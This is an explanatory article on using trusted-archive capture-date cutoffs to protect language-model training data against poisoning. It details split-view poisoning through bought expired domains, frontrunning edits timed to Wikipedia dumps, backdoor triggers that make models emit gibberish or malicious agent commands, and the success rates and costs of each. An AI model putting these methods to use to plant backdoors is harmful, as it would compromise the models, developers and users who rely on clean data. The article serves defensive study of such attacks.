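# Choosing and verifying a cutoff date that protects AI training data from tampering

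## What a trusted snapshot cutoff is

A trusted snapshot cutoff is a rule that allows web content into an AI model's training data only if a trusted archive captured it before a set date. This guards against tampering because anyone who starts planting harmful text on the web after that date cannot get it into the archived copies used for training. The drawback is that the model knows less about recent events, recent software and how people now write.

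Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from more text than any staff could read. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a mid-sized model, gives a training total of 20.7 trillion tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. Much of the text developers use comes from the open web, where anyone can publish and a page's owner can rewrite it at any time without telling the people who copied it.

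### How web text becomes training data

A snapshot is a stored copy of web content as a crawler or publisher recorded it at a given time. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what each server sends back. Developers can run their own crawlers, but other organisations have already done much of the crawling.

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually of more than two billion pages. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl that ran from 7 to 20 August and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, so two pages in the same crawl can have been captured almost two weeks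 apart.

The Wayback Machine, a service of the Internet Archive, shows how a web page looked on different dates. It has saved pages since 1996 and passed one trillion of them in October 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). OPB's *A Peek Inside the Busy Home of the Internet Archive* (2025) reports that the archive takes in about a billion web addresses a day. It is probably more useful to developers for checking individual pages than as a bulk source, because the Internet Archive has added protections after waves of high-volume automated traffic.

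The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's operator, publishes its own snapshots, called dumps, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia's source text. Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page now offers them monthly; a second, mid-month run ended in January 2026 under a task titled *Publish Dumps 2* (2026). According to the note on one research deposit, *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps* from April 2017, the data was deposited because the foundation deletes dumps after about six months. A developer who wants Wikipedia as it stood in 2021 therefore depends on somebody else having kept a copy.

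A snapshot has to be processed before it becomes training text. Common Crawl stores raw server responses in WARC files, the standard format for web archives, and only a small part of that data is readable prose. For August 2026, the compressed WARC files total about 85 tebibytes (a unit slightly larger than the terabyte), while the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from them totals under 6. Many developers do the extraction themselves. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* team ran an extraction program over WARC files to strip out menus and boilerplate, blocked known malicious domains, and kept English and Chinese documents. The team then removed near-duplicates and graded the quality of the remaining documents with fine-tuned language models.

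Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every one. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text across up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it from web crawls. A midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens then concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage teaches the model to handle long documents. Finally, in fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some test.

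A cutoff often can't cover the later stages of training because their data is too new. *Olmo 3*'s fine-tuning set includes synthetic examples, which are text written by other models, and no archive from 2021 contains them. A developer who applies a 2022 cutoff to the web crawl therefore protects the largest body of data but needs other safeguards for the rest.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training content so that the trained model misbehaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a code assistant poisoned to suggest insecure code. It also describes attacks that make a model summarise wrongly or produce nonsense whenever a query contains a certain word or phrase.

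The second kind of behaviour is called a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. One of NIST's examples is a phrase that stops a model from refusing any request. Backdoors worry defenders more than ordinary errors do because a developer who tests the finished model without the trigger sees nothing wrong.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.001% of a dataset was enough for some attacks, including backdoors. It also describes two practical ways to insert poison. An attacker can take over web addresses after a dataset has listed them, or time edits to land just before a snapshot. Filtering the poison out afterwards is a weak remedy. NIST warns that detecting poisoned data within a large training corpus "may be very difficult", and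 the filters in an ordinary pipeline mostly measure language and quality, so a carefully written malicious page can pass them. A rule based on dates avoids this difficulty because it does not require anyone to recognise poison.

### Four dates for one page

Suppose a page that explains how to install a piece of software is dated 2019, and an archive captures it in 2021. In 2024 the domain gets a new owner, who replaces the recommended package with a malicious one but leaves the 2019 date. In 2026 a developer downloads the page to train a model.

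| Date | In the example | Who controls it | Role in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 2019 | The page's owner, who can type any date | None |
| Capture date | 2021 | The archive | Decides whether the copy gets in |
| Date of the change | 2024 | Whoever controls the address | None; outsiders may never learn it |
| Download date | 2026 | The developer | A fresh download counts as a 2026 capture |

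The rule applies to each stored copy of a page separately, so one copy can pass while another fails. With a cutoff of 1 January 2022, it admits the copy that the archive stored in 2021, which has the original instructions. It rejects the text that the address serves in 2026, and it would also reject a copy archived in 2025, even though all three have the same web address and printed date.

Sorting by publication date would let the malicious text in, because the live page still carries "2019". Publication dates are unreliable even on honest pages, because software has to extract them from the page. *CORTEX* (2026), a project for organising web-scale text, found that its main extraction tool did not do this reliably and added a second tool. The capture date instead comes from the archive's own records. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, each entry in Common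 Crawl's index gives the time at which the crawler fetched the page, along with the file, position and length of the stored record. A developer can use the entry to find the exact bytes captured at that time.

A developer can easily lose that link to the bytes by taking a list of addresses that an archive captured before 2022, concluding that everything on it is old enough, and then fetching the pages afresh. In the example, this retrieves the malicious version even though the address has an acceptable capture date. Web content also changes a good deal when nobody intends harm. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues rechecked a 2018 list of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. OPB reports that some US federal web pages vanished in early 2025 after the change of administration, and many came back altered.

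The date check has to come before duplicates are removed. *Olmo 3*'s pipeline keeps the most recent copy of a duplicated page by crawl date, which is sensible for a developer who wants fresh text. But if the 2021 and 2025 copies of the installation page were similar enough to count as duplicates, the pipeline would keep only the 2025 copy. A later date check would then remove that copy, leaving the page out of the training set.

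The rule will also exclude plenty of genuine material. A page published in 2019 but first archived in 2023 fails a 2022 cutoff, because there may be no way to tell it from a page that someone wrote in 2023 and backdated.

### Knowledge cutoffs are usually something else

Most developers already state some kind of cutoff date. A knowledge cutoff is the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data, and *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the time when that data was gathered. A model's actual knowledge often ends earlier. JoyAI-LLM Flash, described in an April 2026 report, used Common Crawl data up to October 2025, and Olmo 3, released in December 2025, used web data up to 31 December 2024. These dates seem to be by-products of a schedule, since collection has to stop before processing and training can start. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training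 and evaluation alone took about 56 days.

A cutoff for security is based instead on when tampering is likely to have begun or become common, which may be years before collection could have stopped. It is also stricter, because a trusted snapshot cutoff of October 2025 would mean that an archive held every admitted copy by that date. A knowledge cutoff of October 2025 indicates only roughly how recent the model's information is, and it would be accurate even if the developer had fetched every page live that month from whoever then owned the address.

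The two can coincide. A developer who builds a web corpus entirely from the stored files of old crawls has in effect applied a trusted snapshot cutoff to that corpus, even if security was not the reason, provided that the files are intact and nothing newer came in by another route. Models used to prepare the data can be one such route. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* graded documents with models from the Qwen family, and *Olmo 3* trains on text that models generated. If the grading or generating model learned from web data later than the cutoff, tampering with that data could indirectly influence the new model.

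### What an earlier date buys, and what it costs

An earlier cutoff gives attackers less time to tamper with the data, but it also leaves the model with less recent knowledge. Neither effect changes at a constant rate as the cutoff date moves.

A cutoff completely stops an attacker who started after the date, but it does nothing about text that another attacker planted earlier. Moving the date back from 2024 to 2022 improves security only to the extent that somebody planted text in between, which developers can rarely observe. They therefore have to estimate the benefit largely by judging when attackers became active.

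The loss of newer data is easier to see, and perhaps smaller than the number of missing crawls suggests. Each month that a developer gives up means one fewer crawl of some two billion pages; Common Crawl's October 2026 release had 2.16 billion. But of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl, only 0.7 billion came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, so about two thirds came from addresses it already knew. The content at those addresses may have changed, but Cheng and colleagues, who compared text in crawl data with dated versions of Wikipedia articles, found that a 2023 crawl contains many versions going back as far as 2016. Older snapshots cannot supply new material, such as events since the cutoff, the current version of a programming library, or words that have since come into use.

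A cutoff date does not remove poison added before it. If someone had tampered with the installation page in 2020, the 2021 copy would contain the change and still pass the check. Wikipedia's moderators often revert vandalism within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a dump taken before the revert keeps the bad edit permanently. For Common Crawl, they see no trusted "golden" snapshot to compare against and no curator who could pick out malicious edits. "Trusted" therefore means only that the archive accurately records what it received and when, even if the content is false.

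A capture date also doesn't protect the stored data afterwards. Years may pass between capture and training, and in that time the files may go through mirrors, third parties who repackage them, and the developer's own disks. Common Crawl describes its WARC files as "immutable once written", but that applies only to its own store, not to copies held by others. Someone with write access to such a copy could insert new text in 2026 and leave the 2021 capture date in place. The standard precaution, which NIST recommends for web-scale datasets, is for the publisher to release cryptographic hashes and for downloaders to check them. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. It helps only if it dates from before the tampering, because a hash first computed in 2026 can't show what the file held in 2021.

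## Attacks that use expired domains and predictable snapshot times

Researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data does to a model before anyone looked closely at how an attacker would get it into a large dataset. Most of them assumed that the attacker could edit the training set. Carlini and colleagues addressed this gap in a study released in 2023 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They assume an attacker with little skill, little money and no inside contacts, who knows only what a dataset's publishers have put online.

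Both attacks, taking over web addresses that a dataset has already listed and editing pages just before a snapshot, depend on timing. A trusted snapshot cutoff is a rule about time, so it works well against them. However, it protects only developers who train on stored copies, and only against tampering that happened after the copy was made.

### Lists of addresses and stored copies

Web-scale datasets come in two forms. Some publishers distribute a list of web addresses, each paired with fixed text, usually an image caption, and users have to download the images from those addresses. Other publishers, including Common Crawl and the Wikimedia Foundation, distribute stored copies of the content.

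Dataset publishers often distribute lists of web addresses instead of the files for practical reasons. LAION-5B, for example, contains five billion image addresses with captions. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would also raise copyright and privacy problems.

A published list of web addresses may stay the same for years, but each user downloads whatever those addresses serve at the time. If the publisher distributes stored copies instead, everyone gets the same content, so an attacker has to act before the crawler arrives.

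### Buying the domain behind an old address

Companies called registrars lease domain names for a limited period, and if the holder doesn't renew, anyone can lease the name next. The new holder controls every address under that name, including addresses added to a dataset years earlier. Criminals have long taken over the lapsed domains of defunct banks, and lapsed domains from which other websites were still loading code, to serve malware or steal data.

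In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a web address serves after a training dataset has listed it and before users download the content. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download it, because the poisoned content can stay in place for as long as the domain registration lasts.

To measure how much existing data was vulnerable to this attack, Carlini and colleagues used the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, to look up every domain in ten image datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist. Then they checked whether a registrar was offering the name for sale. They excluded names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter tends to be slow and expensive. They later added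 three datasets from 2023. The table shows a selection of the datasets, and the figures in the last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M (captioned web images) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
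| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older lists are generally more vulnerable because more of their domains have had time to expire, but new lists aren't safe either. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, during the study, and the team checked it that day. Someone with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some of the earliest domains had expired before the list was released.

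These percentages are small, but some attacks need very little poisoned data. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of a dataset (about 41,000 images for LAION-400M) cost at most $60 a year. The price is low because a single cheap domain can host many of the listed images, and an attacker would buy such domains first.

### Downloads, past abuse and a trained model

A bought domain harms only people who download the dataset after the purchase. Many of these lists were already years old, so the attack would have little practical effect if everyone was reusing old copies. To find out whether people were still downloading the images, the team bought six domains for each of the original ten datasets (the three with the most listed images, and three at random) and recorded requests for twelve months from August 2022. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request, so nobody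 received altered data.

The team's domains received about 15 million requests a month, and the team had to separate people downloading a dataset from search engines and other crawlers that visit everything. They counted a computer as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for listed images. For CC-3M, this reduced the count from 2,401 computers a month to 64. The datasets list their images in random order, and most of the downloaders requested them in exactly that order, which is hard to explain unless they were reading from the list.

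Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads over six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. LAION-400M had at least ten a month, and Conceptual 12M, a 2021 dataset of 12 million captioned images, had more than 33. The true numbers are probably higher, because the method misses anyone who split a download across several machines. It also misses people who downloaded only part of a dataset, as most users of the billion-image datasets apparently do.

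They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They considered a domain suspicious if both its images and its ownership had changed since the dataset's release. For CC-3M, they had the original images to compare against. Among domains with more than ten images, one met both conditions, and it belonged to a squatter who served an advertisement in place of every image. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, found two more domains, but both still had their original owners, who had let a DNS record lapse and had re-encoded their images.

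LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original image files. The team had only numerical summaries of them, which a neural network had produced when the dataset was built. By August 2022, 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that no longer matched its summary. The team inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

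That is decent evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack on either dataset by then, but weaker evidence against a small or careful one. A few thousand domains out of 4.2 million is a small sample, and an attacker can alter an image in ways that barely change its numerical summary. The LAION-400M search also stops in August 2022, before the study made public how little the attack cost.

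So little control may not be enough to harm a model, especially since buying a domain lets the attacker change the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. The attacker can get around this by picking images whose captions already contain the right word.

The team tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and for each label found 1,000 captions that contained it and whose images were hosted on domains that were cheap to buy. For example, they replaced all 1,000 images for "apple" with copies of one unrelated picture. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject ten harmless pictures as unsafe. For each picture, they used 1,000 captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe. The domains for either goal would have cost less than $1,000 in total. The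 team then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text, on the altered data.

The model gave the false label to six of the ten pictures in the first test, and the filter rejected about 90% of the targets in the second. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset, or 1,000 out of 408 million. An appendix to the study mistakenly gives a tenth of that percentage. The success rates are rough because they come from ten targets per goal and a single training run, but they are enough to show that such small attacks can work. An attacker could have bought at least 200 times as much of LAION-400M for $1,000. How far these results apply to language models depends on how much poisoned data is needed to attack them, which other experiments have measured directly.

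### The fix that publishers mostly left out

A simple defence against split-view poisoning is for the publisher of a list to include a cryptographic hash of each image, so that the downloader can discard any image whose hash doesn't match.

In 2022 only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had such hashes, and hardly anyone used them. Of the six most popular download scripts the team examined for each of the two, only one could check the hashes. After the team contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes of their images, including CC-3M and LAION-400M. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

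Peer reviewers for the 2024 symposium objected that the attack works "only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent", so it exposes no flaw in established security methods and no vulnerability that the field had overlooked. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the attack depends on missing protection but disagreed with the reviewers' conclusion, replying that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. They compared the attack to SQL injection, a common way of breaking into databases that still causes damage because programmers don't always apply the complete defence that has existed for years. Three more datasets released after the first version of the study also lacked hashes: a multimodal version of the C4 web corpus, Falcon RefinedWeb, and OBELISC.

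The reply seems right in practice, because a developer downloading from an existing list is not helped by protection that its publisher could have added but didn't. Publishers can also have a reason to leave that protection out. Honest websites often resize and recompress their images, so strict hash checking discards much of an old dataset. Carlini and colleagues say that LAION-400M's publishers made the hashes optional because many users would prefer a more accurate model to a safer one.

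The objection also applies only to split-view poisoning, because hashes can't reveal a malicious edit that was already in the file when the publisher computed them.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism too quickly for split-view poisoning to work there. Frontrunning poisoning can still work because the attacker makes a malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot records the page, so the edit only has to last until then. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so developers who want the encyclopedia use the official dumps, which keep the edit even after editors undo it on the live page.

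In 2022, an attacker could fairly easily predict when a dump of English Wikipedia would reach a given article. If the attacker had to guess, the attack would rarely work. Dumps began on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in order of article number, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time and live progress figures. The pace hardly varied between dumps, so if one dump reached an article after nine hours, the next would reach it after about nine hours too.

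The dumps don't record when the program copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues estimated it from the public edit history. The copy must have come after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. For a rarely edited article, those two edits can be days apart, but its neighbours in the same block narrow the range because the program copied them just before and just after. This method estimated past copying times to within 27 minutes on average. Predictions for the next dump were then mostly within another half hour, leaving an attacker with about an hour of uncertainty.

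The researchers used Wikipedia's edit history to estimate how long malicious edits last, because they considered it unethical to vandalise pages and time the response. They searched all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments containing words that editors use when they undo something. They assumed that each of these edits undid the one immediately before it, and took the gap between the two as the reversion time. This sometimes underestimates the reversion time, since the real vandalism may have been several edits back. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

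An attacker has to make an edit early enough to get into the dump, but late enough that editors don't have time to undo it first. The team calculated the chance of success for each article, pessimistically requiring the edit to land before the earliest time the program might have copied the article and survive until the latest. With the best choice of timing, the average over all articles was 6.5%, meaning that share of edits would have ended up in the English dump.

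The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how the study describes it. To poison 6.5% of the articles, someone would have to vandalise the entire encyclopedia in about a day, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans the internet addresses of vandals. The study acknowledges that these measures would probably keep an attacker well below the figure. It also uses the best timing chosen with hindsight, which somewhat overstates an attacker's chances. But it assumes only one attempt per article, and someone who cared about a particular page could try again after each revert.

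A 6.5% chance per edit is still much better than guessing. Reversions in the study took 2.5 hours on average, and the twice-monthly dumps were about 365 hours apart, so an edit made at a random moment would have had very roughly a 0.7% chance of landing in a dump. Knowing the schedule raised that chance at least ninefold.

The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. The estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their timing is more predictable. Some of the lowest estimates are misleading and don't show that those Wikipedias are safe. In Slovak and Slovenian, edits are so infrequent that the method can't determine the copying time, and the pessimistic assumptions then push the estimate towards zero.

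All of these figures are estimates from public records. Nobody made a test edit, and the people who compiled the list of words that mark a reversion don't edit the Wikipedias in question. The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure, and it is worrying for developers working in languages other than English, who tend to depend more on Wikipedia. For example, the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained only on Wikipedia text, in 104 languages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of text that attackers plant on other people's sites, raises a similar worry about the wider web, which is that an attacker may need less text to make up a large share of a language's online text when there is little of it.

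### How Wikimedia's dumps have changed

The team told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged it. The dump process has changed since then, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the main task for the new system, lists guaranteed service levels and switching off the old exports as the aims, and doesn't mention tampering.

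The old system works through the articles one after another. The new one, which has supplied public exports since January 2026, reads from tables that Wikimedia keeps up to date. Under the design in Wikimedia's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, each edit reaches the main table after about an hour. A daily job then compares recent entries with Wikipedia's database, and a monthly job does the same for the full history. Both jobs check only for missing or garbled versions, so a malicious edit that arrives intact will pass. The exports also come with SHA-256 hashes, as Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* records, but these protect the file only after Wikimedia has made it.

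The new export process probably changes the timing of a frontrunning attack without preventing it. Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* schedules the exports for the 1st of the month. In one full run, the export of English Wikipedia's history took about 26 hours, but the length of the job should matter less now that the program reads from a prepared table. The export of current pages depends on when that table last took in new edits, and Wikimedia's *Spike: Figure how best to produce wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* records the decision to update it daily. If the update runs at a regular hour, every article has roughly the same deadline. It would then be easier than before to attack a single page, because the attacker wouldn't need to estimate its place in the queue. An attacker with thousands of target pages would have to edit them all at once, which rate limits and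 bans are good at stopping. The 6.5% estimate is for the old process and shouldn't be applied to the new one.

The old process is also still running. The Wikimedia Foundation's download page marks the old XML dumps as deprecated and points users to the new exports. But according to the engineer in charge, the foundation is retiring only two groups of files and has no plan to remove the file that contains the articles, templates and file descriptions. That file is a natural choice for training, and the old weakness presumably remains for anyone who still uses it, although attackers now have one chance a month instead of two because the mid-month run has ended.

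Some AI companies now get Wikipedia's content through Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service that named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners in January 2026. Its *What are the advantages of using the Snapshot API* describes full snapshots updated at the end of each day (UTC), so an attacker can also predict this capture time. Knowing the time may be of limited use, because the next day's snapshot can drop an edit that editors have reverted, and an outsider can't easily tell which day's copy a developer will train on.

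### What the capture date has to apply to

A developer who sets a cutoff of 1 January 2022 and wants images with captions cannot rely on LAION-400M's 2021 release date, because only the addresses and captions date from 2021. If the developer downloads the images in December 2026, every one of them is a 2026 capture, and anyone who has since bought a lapsed domain controls what it serves. Downloading images today from an old list of addresses therefore gives no protection. It is, if anything, more dangerous than using a recent list, because more of the old list's domains will have expired.

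Datasets that mix text and images need the same care, because a publisher may distribute the stored text of a web page but only link to its images. The cutoff then protects the text but not the images, which an attacker could still replace.

Stored copies protect against changes made after the capture, but not against a domain that changed hands before the crawler's visit. People were exploiting the reputations of expired domains well before they had AI training data in mind, so old crawls probably contain a fair number of pages from such domains. Most of these pages are likely to be advertising and spam, which is a nuisance in a training set but not a deliberate backdoor.

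With Wikipedia, the developer applies the cutoff to whole dumps, and choosing the date in hindsight has some advantage. A frontrunner has to know which dump to target, and a developer who announces in March that the next model will use the April dump gives that away. If the developer instead decides in 2026 to use a dump from 2021, it is too late for anyone who learns of the choice to edit Wikipedia as it stood then. An attacker could still have vandalized Wikipedia before every dump in the hope that somebody would later use one, but that would have taken months of repeated vandalism, which editors would have had many more chances to notice.

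The table below assumes that nobody has altered the archive's files since the capture.

| Attack | Does a cutoff on capture date stop it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over a domain after the cutoff, and the developer trains on stored copies | Yes | The archive captured the page before the cutoff, and the developer uses those stored bytes |
| Someone takes over a domain after the cutoff, and the developer downloads from an old list of addresses | No | The download is a new capture, whatever the age of the list; only hashes of the original content would expose the change |
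| Someone takes over a domain before the cutoff, and a crawler then records it | No | The stored copy already holds the attacker's content, with a genuine early date |
| Someone edits Wikipedia just before a dump that is later than the cutoff | Yes | The developer uses only dumps that Wikimedia completed before the cutoff |
| Someone edits Wikipedia just before a dump that is earlier than the cutoff | No | The dump keeps the edit even if editors undid it minutes later |

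## Estimating how much poison newer web data may carry

A developer who moves a cutoff from 2024 to 2026 takes in two more years of web pages, along with anything attackers planted in them. Nobody can count the planted pages, so a rough estimate has to come from three quantities: how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model, how likely a planted document is to reach the training set, and how many documents people are planting. Researchers have measured the number needed and estimated the odds of reaching the training set by one common route, but they know much less about how many documents people are planting.

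### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to train language models from scratch on poisoned text and check whether the effect lasted through fine-tuning. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset. Poison made up 0.1% of the text.

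Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. One made the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger, one made it repeat private text from its instructions, and one, which needed no trigger, made it favour a certain product or a false claim. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests, failed because ordinary safety training overwrote it. The gibberish attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the text.

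Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a lot of text, and for JoyAI-LLM Flash it would be about 20 billion tokens. If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, models would become harder to poison as their training sets grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a larger model takes about as many poison samples as poisoning a smaller one. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other groups, trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained most of them on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, which comes to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They trained some of the smaller models on half or twice that ratio.

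The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

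The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

The team also continued training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen largely determined whether the attack succeeded. When they poisoned fine-tuning data instead, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for fine-tuning an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, although no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

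There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of 250. First, Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and they tested straight after pretraining, without the fine-tuning that a real model goes through. Further training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor. Second, JoyAI-LLM Flash's training total is about 80 times the size of their largest dataset. A few hundred documents may well be enough for a simple backdoor at that scale too, but that is an extrapolation.

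### Harder behaviours need far more

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor closer to what a serious attacker would want. It was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, then turned each into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. Only the pretraining data contained poison.

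The team tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The team ran each agent 32 times on every prompt and counted the prompts on which it produced the malicious command at least once.

| Poisoned documents | Triggers tested | Prompts with at least one malicious command, after all fine-tuning |
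|---|---|---|
| 250 | Both | 0% |
| 2,500 | Both | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Rare characters only | 0.6% to 20.8% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the text) | Both | 2.1% to 92.7% |

The 92.7% is for the largest model with the file-path trigger. On a single try, that model produced the command about half the time. These results used documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Documents that imitated chat transcripts reached only 3.2% with the same model and trigger. This makes filtering harder, because the more effective prose documents are also harder to spot than transcripts.

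So the figure of 250 does not apply to this behaviour. The table can't provide a replacement, because the rows below 500,000 documents come from single training runs and results vary widely by chance. Three runs of the largest model with the same recipe, the rare-character trigger and 0.1% poison ended at values from 3.8% to 20.0%. It is also unclear whether the extra documents are needed because the behaviour is complicated or because it has to survive fine-tuning.

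It seems sensible to estimate risk with at least two thresholds: a few hundred poisoned documents for a crude trigger, and tens or hundreds of thousands for a backdoor that takes over an agent. The second threshold could be lower for larger models, since Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable at the same share of poison, and their largest model is small by current standards.

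### From a planted comment to a training document

An attacker who controls no websites can still post on other people's. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the inclusion probability for this route, which is the chance that content an attacker tries to plant ends up in the final training set. The paper splits the route into three steps and measures each on real pages from Common Crawl.

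The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in their stored copies with short questions and answers, about 37 words each, and ran a text-extraction program on the pages. The program kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases.

Finally, they applied the filters used to build Olmo 3's training data. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. Language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the original pages.

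Multiplying the three steps gives the overall chance:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013). That would be a lot of work by hand, but a program could do it easily. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

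The attacker could need considerably more attempts. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, but the researchers' breakdown shows that only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments. The researchers didn't measure how many, because they tested posting only on private copies of websites to avoid harming real ones. They also started from pages that a crawler had already visited, whereas an attacker can't be sure which pages the next crawl will reach.

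How much poison gets through filtering depends heavily on whose filters a developer uses. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested three published pipelines on text from an online service that produces deliberately faulty training data. The pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the text. It looked like technical documentation, so the percentages don't apply to comments, but they suggest that an estimate based on one developer's filters could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another's.

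The calculation also combines figures for two different kinds of text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were mostly random tokens, while the 0.13% is for fluent comments. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the researchers tried this on pages with planted text, only 1.2% of the gibberish attacks survived, compared with 65.3% of the claims that one brand was better than another. The 190,000 attempts are best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a simple attack whose text passes the filters.

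Anyone can pay to place advertisements on thousands of sites at once, but their inclusion probability is close to zero however much an attacker spends. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before the browser runs the code that fetches the advertisement. Among more than a million advertising slots on stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots held advertisements, but usually in separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach. The little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms themselves.

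### What planted comments did to models

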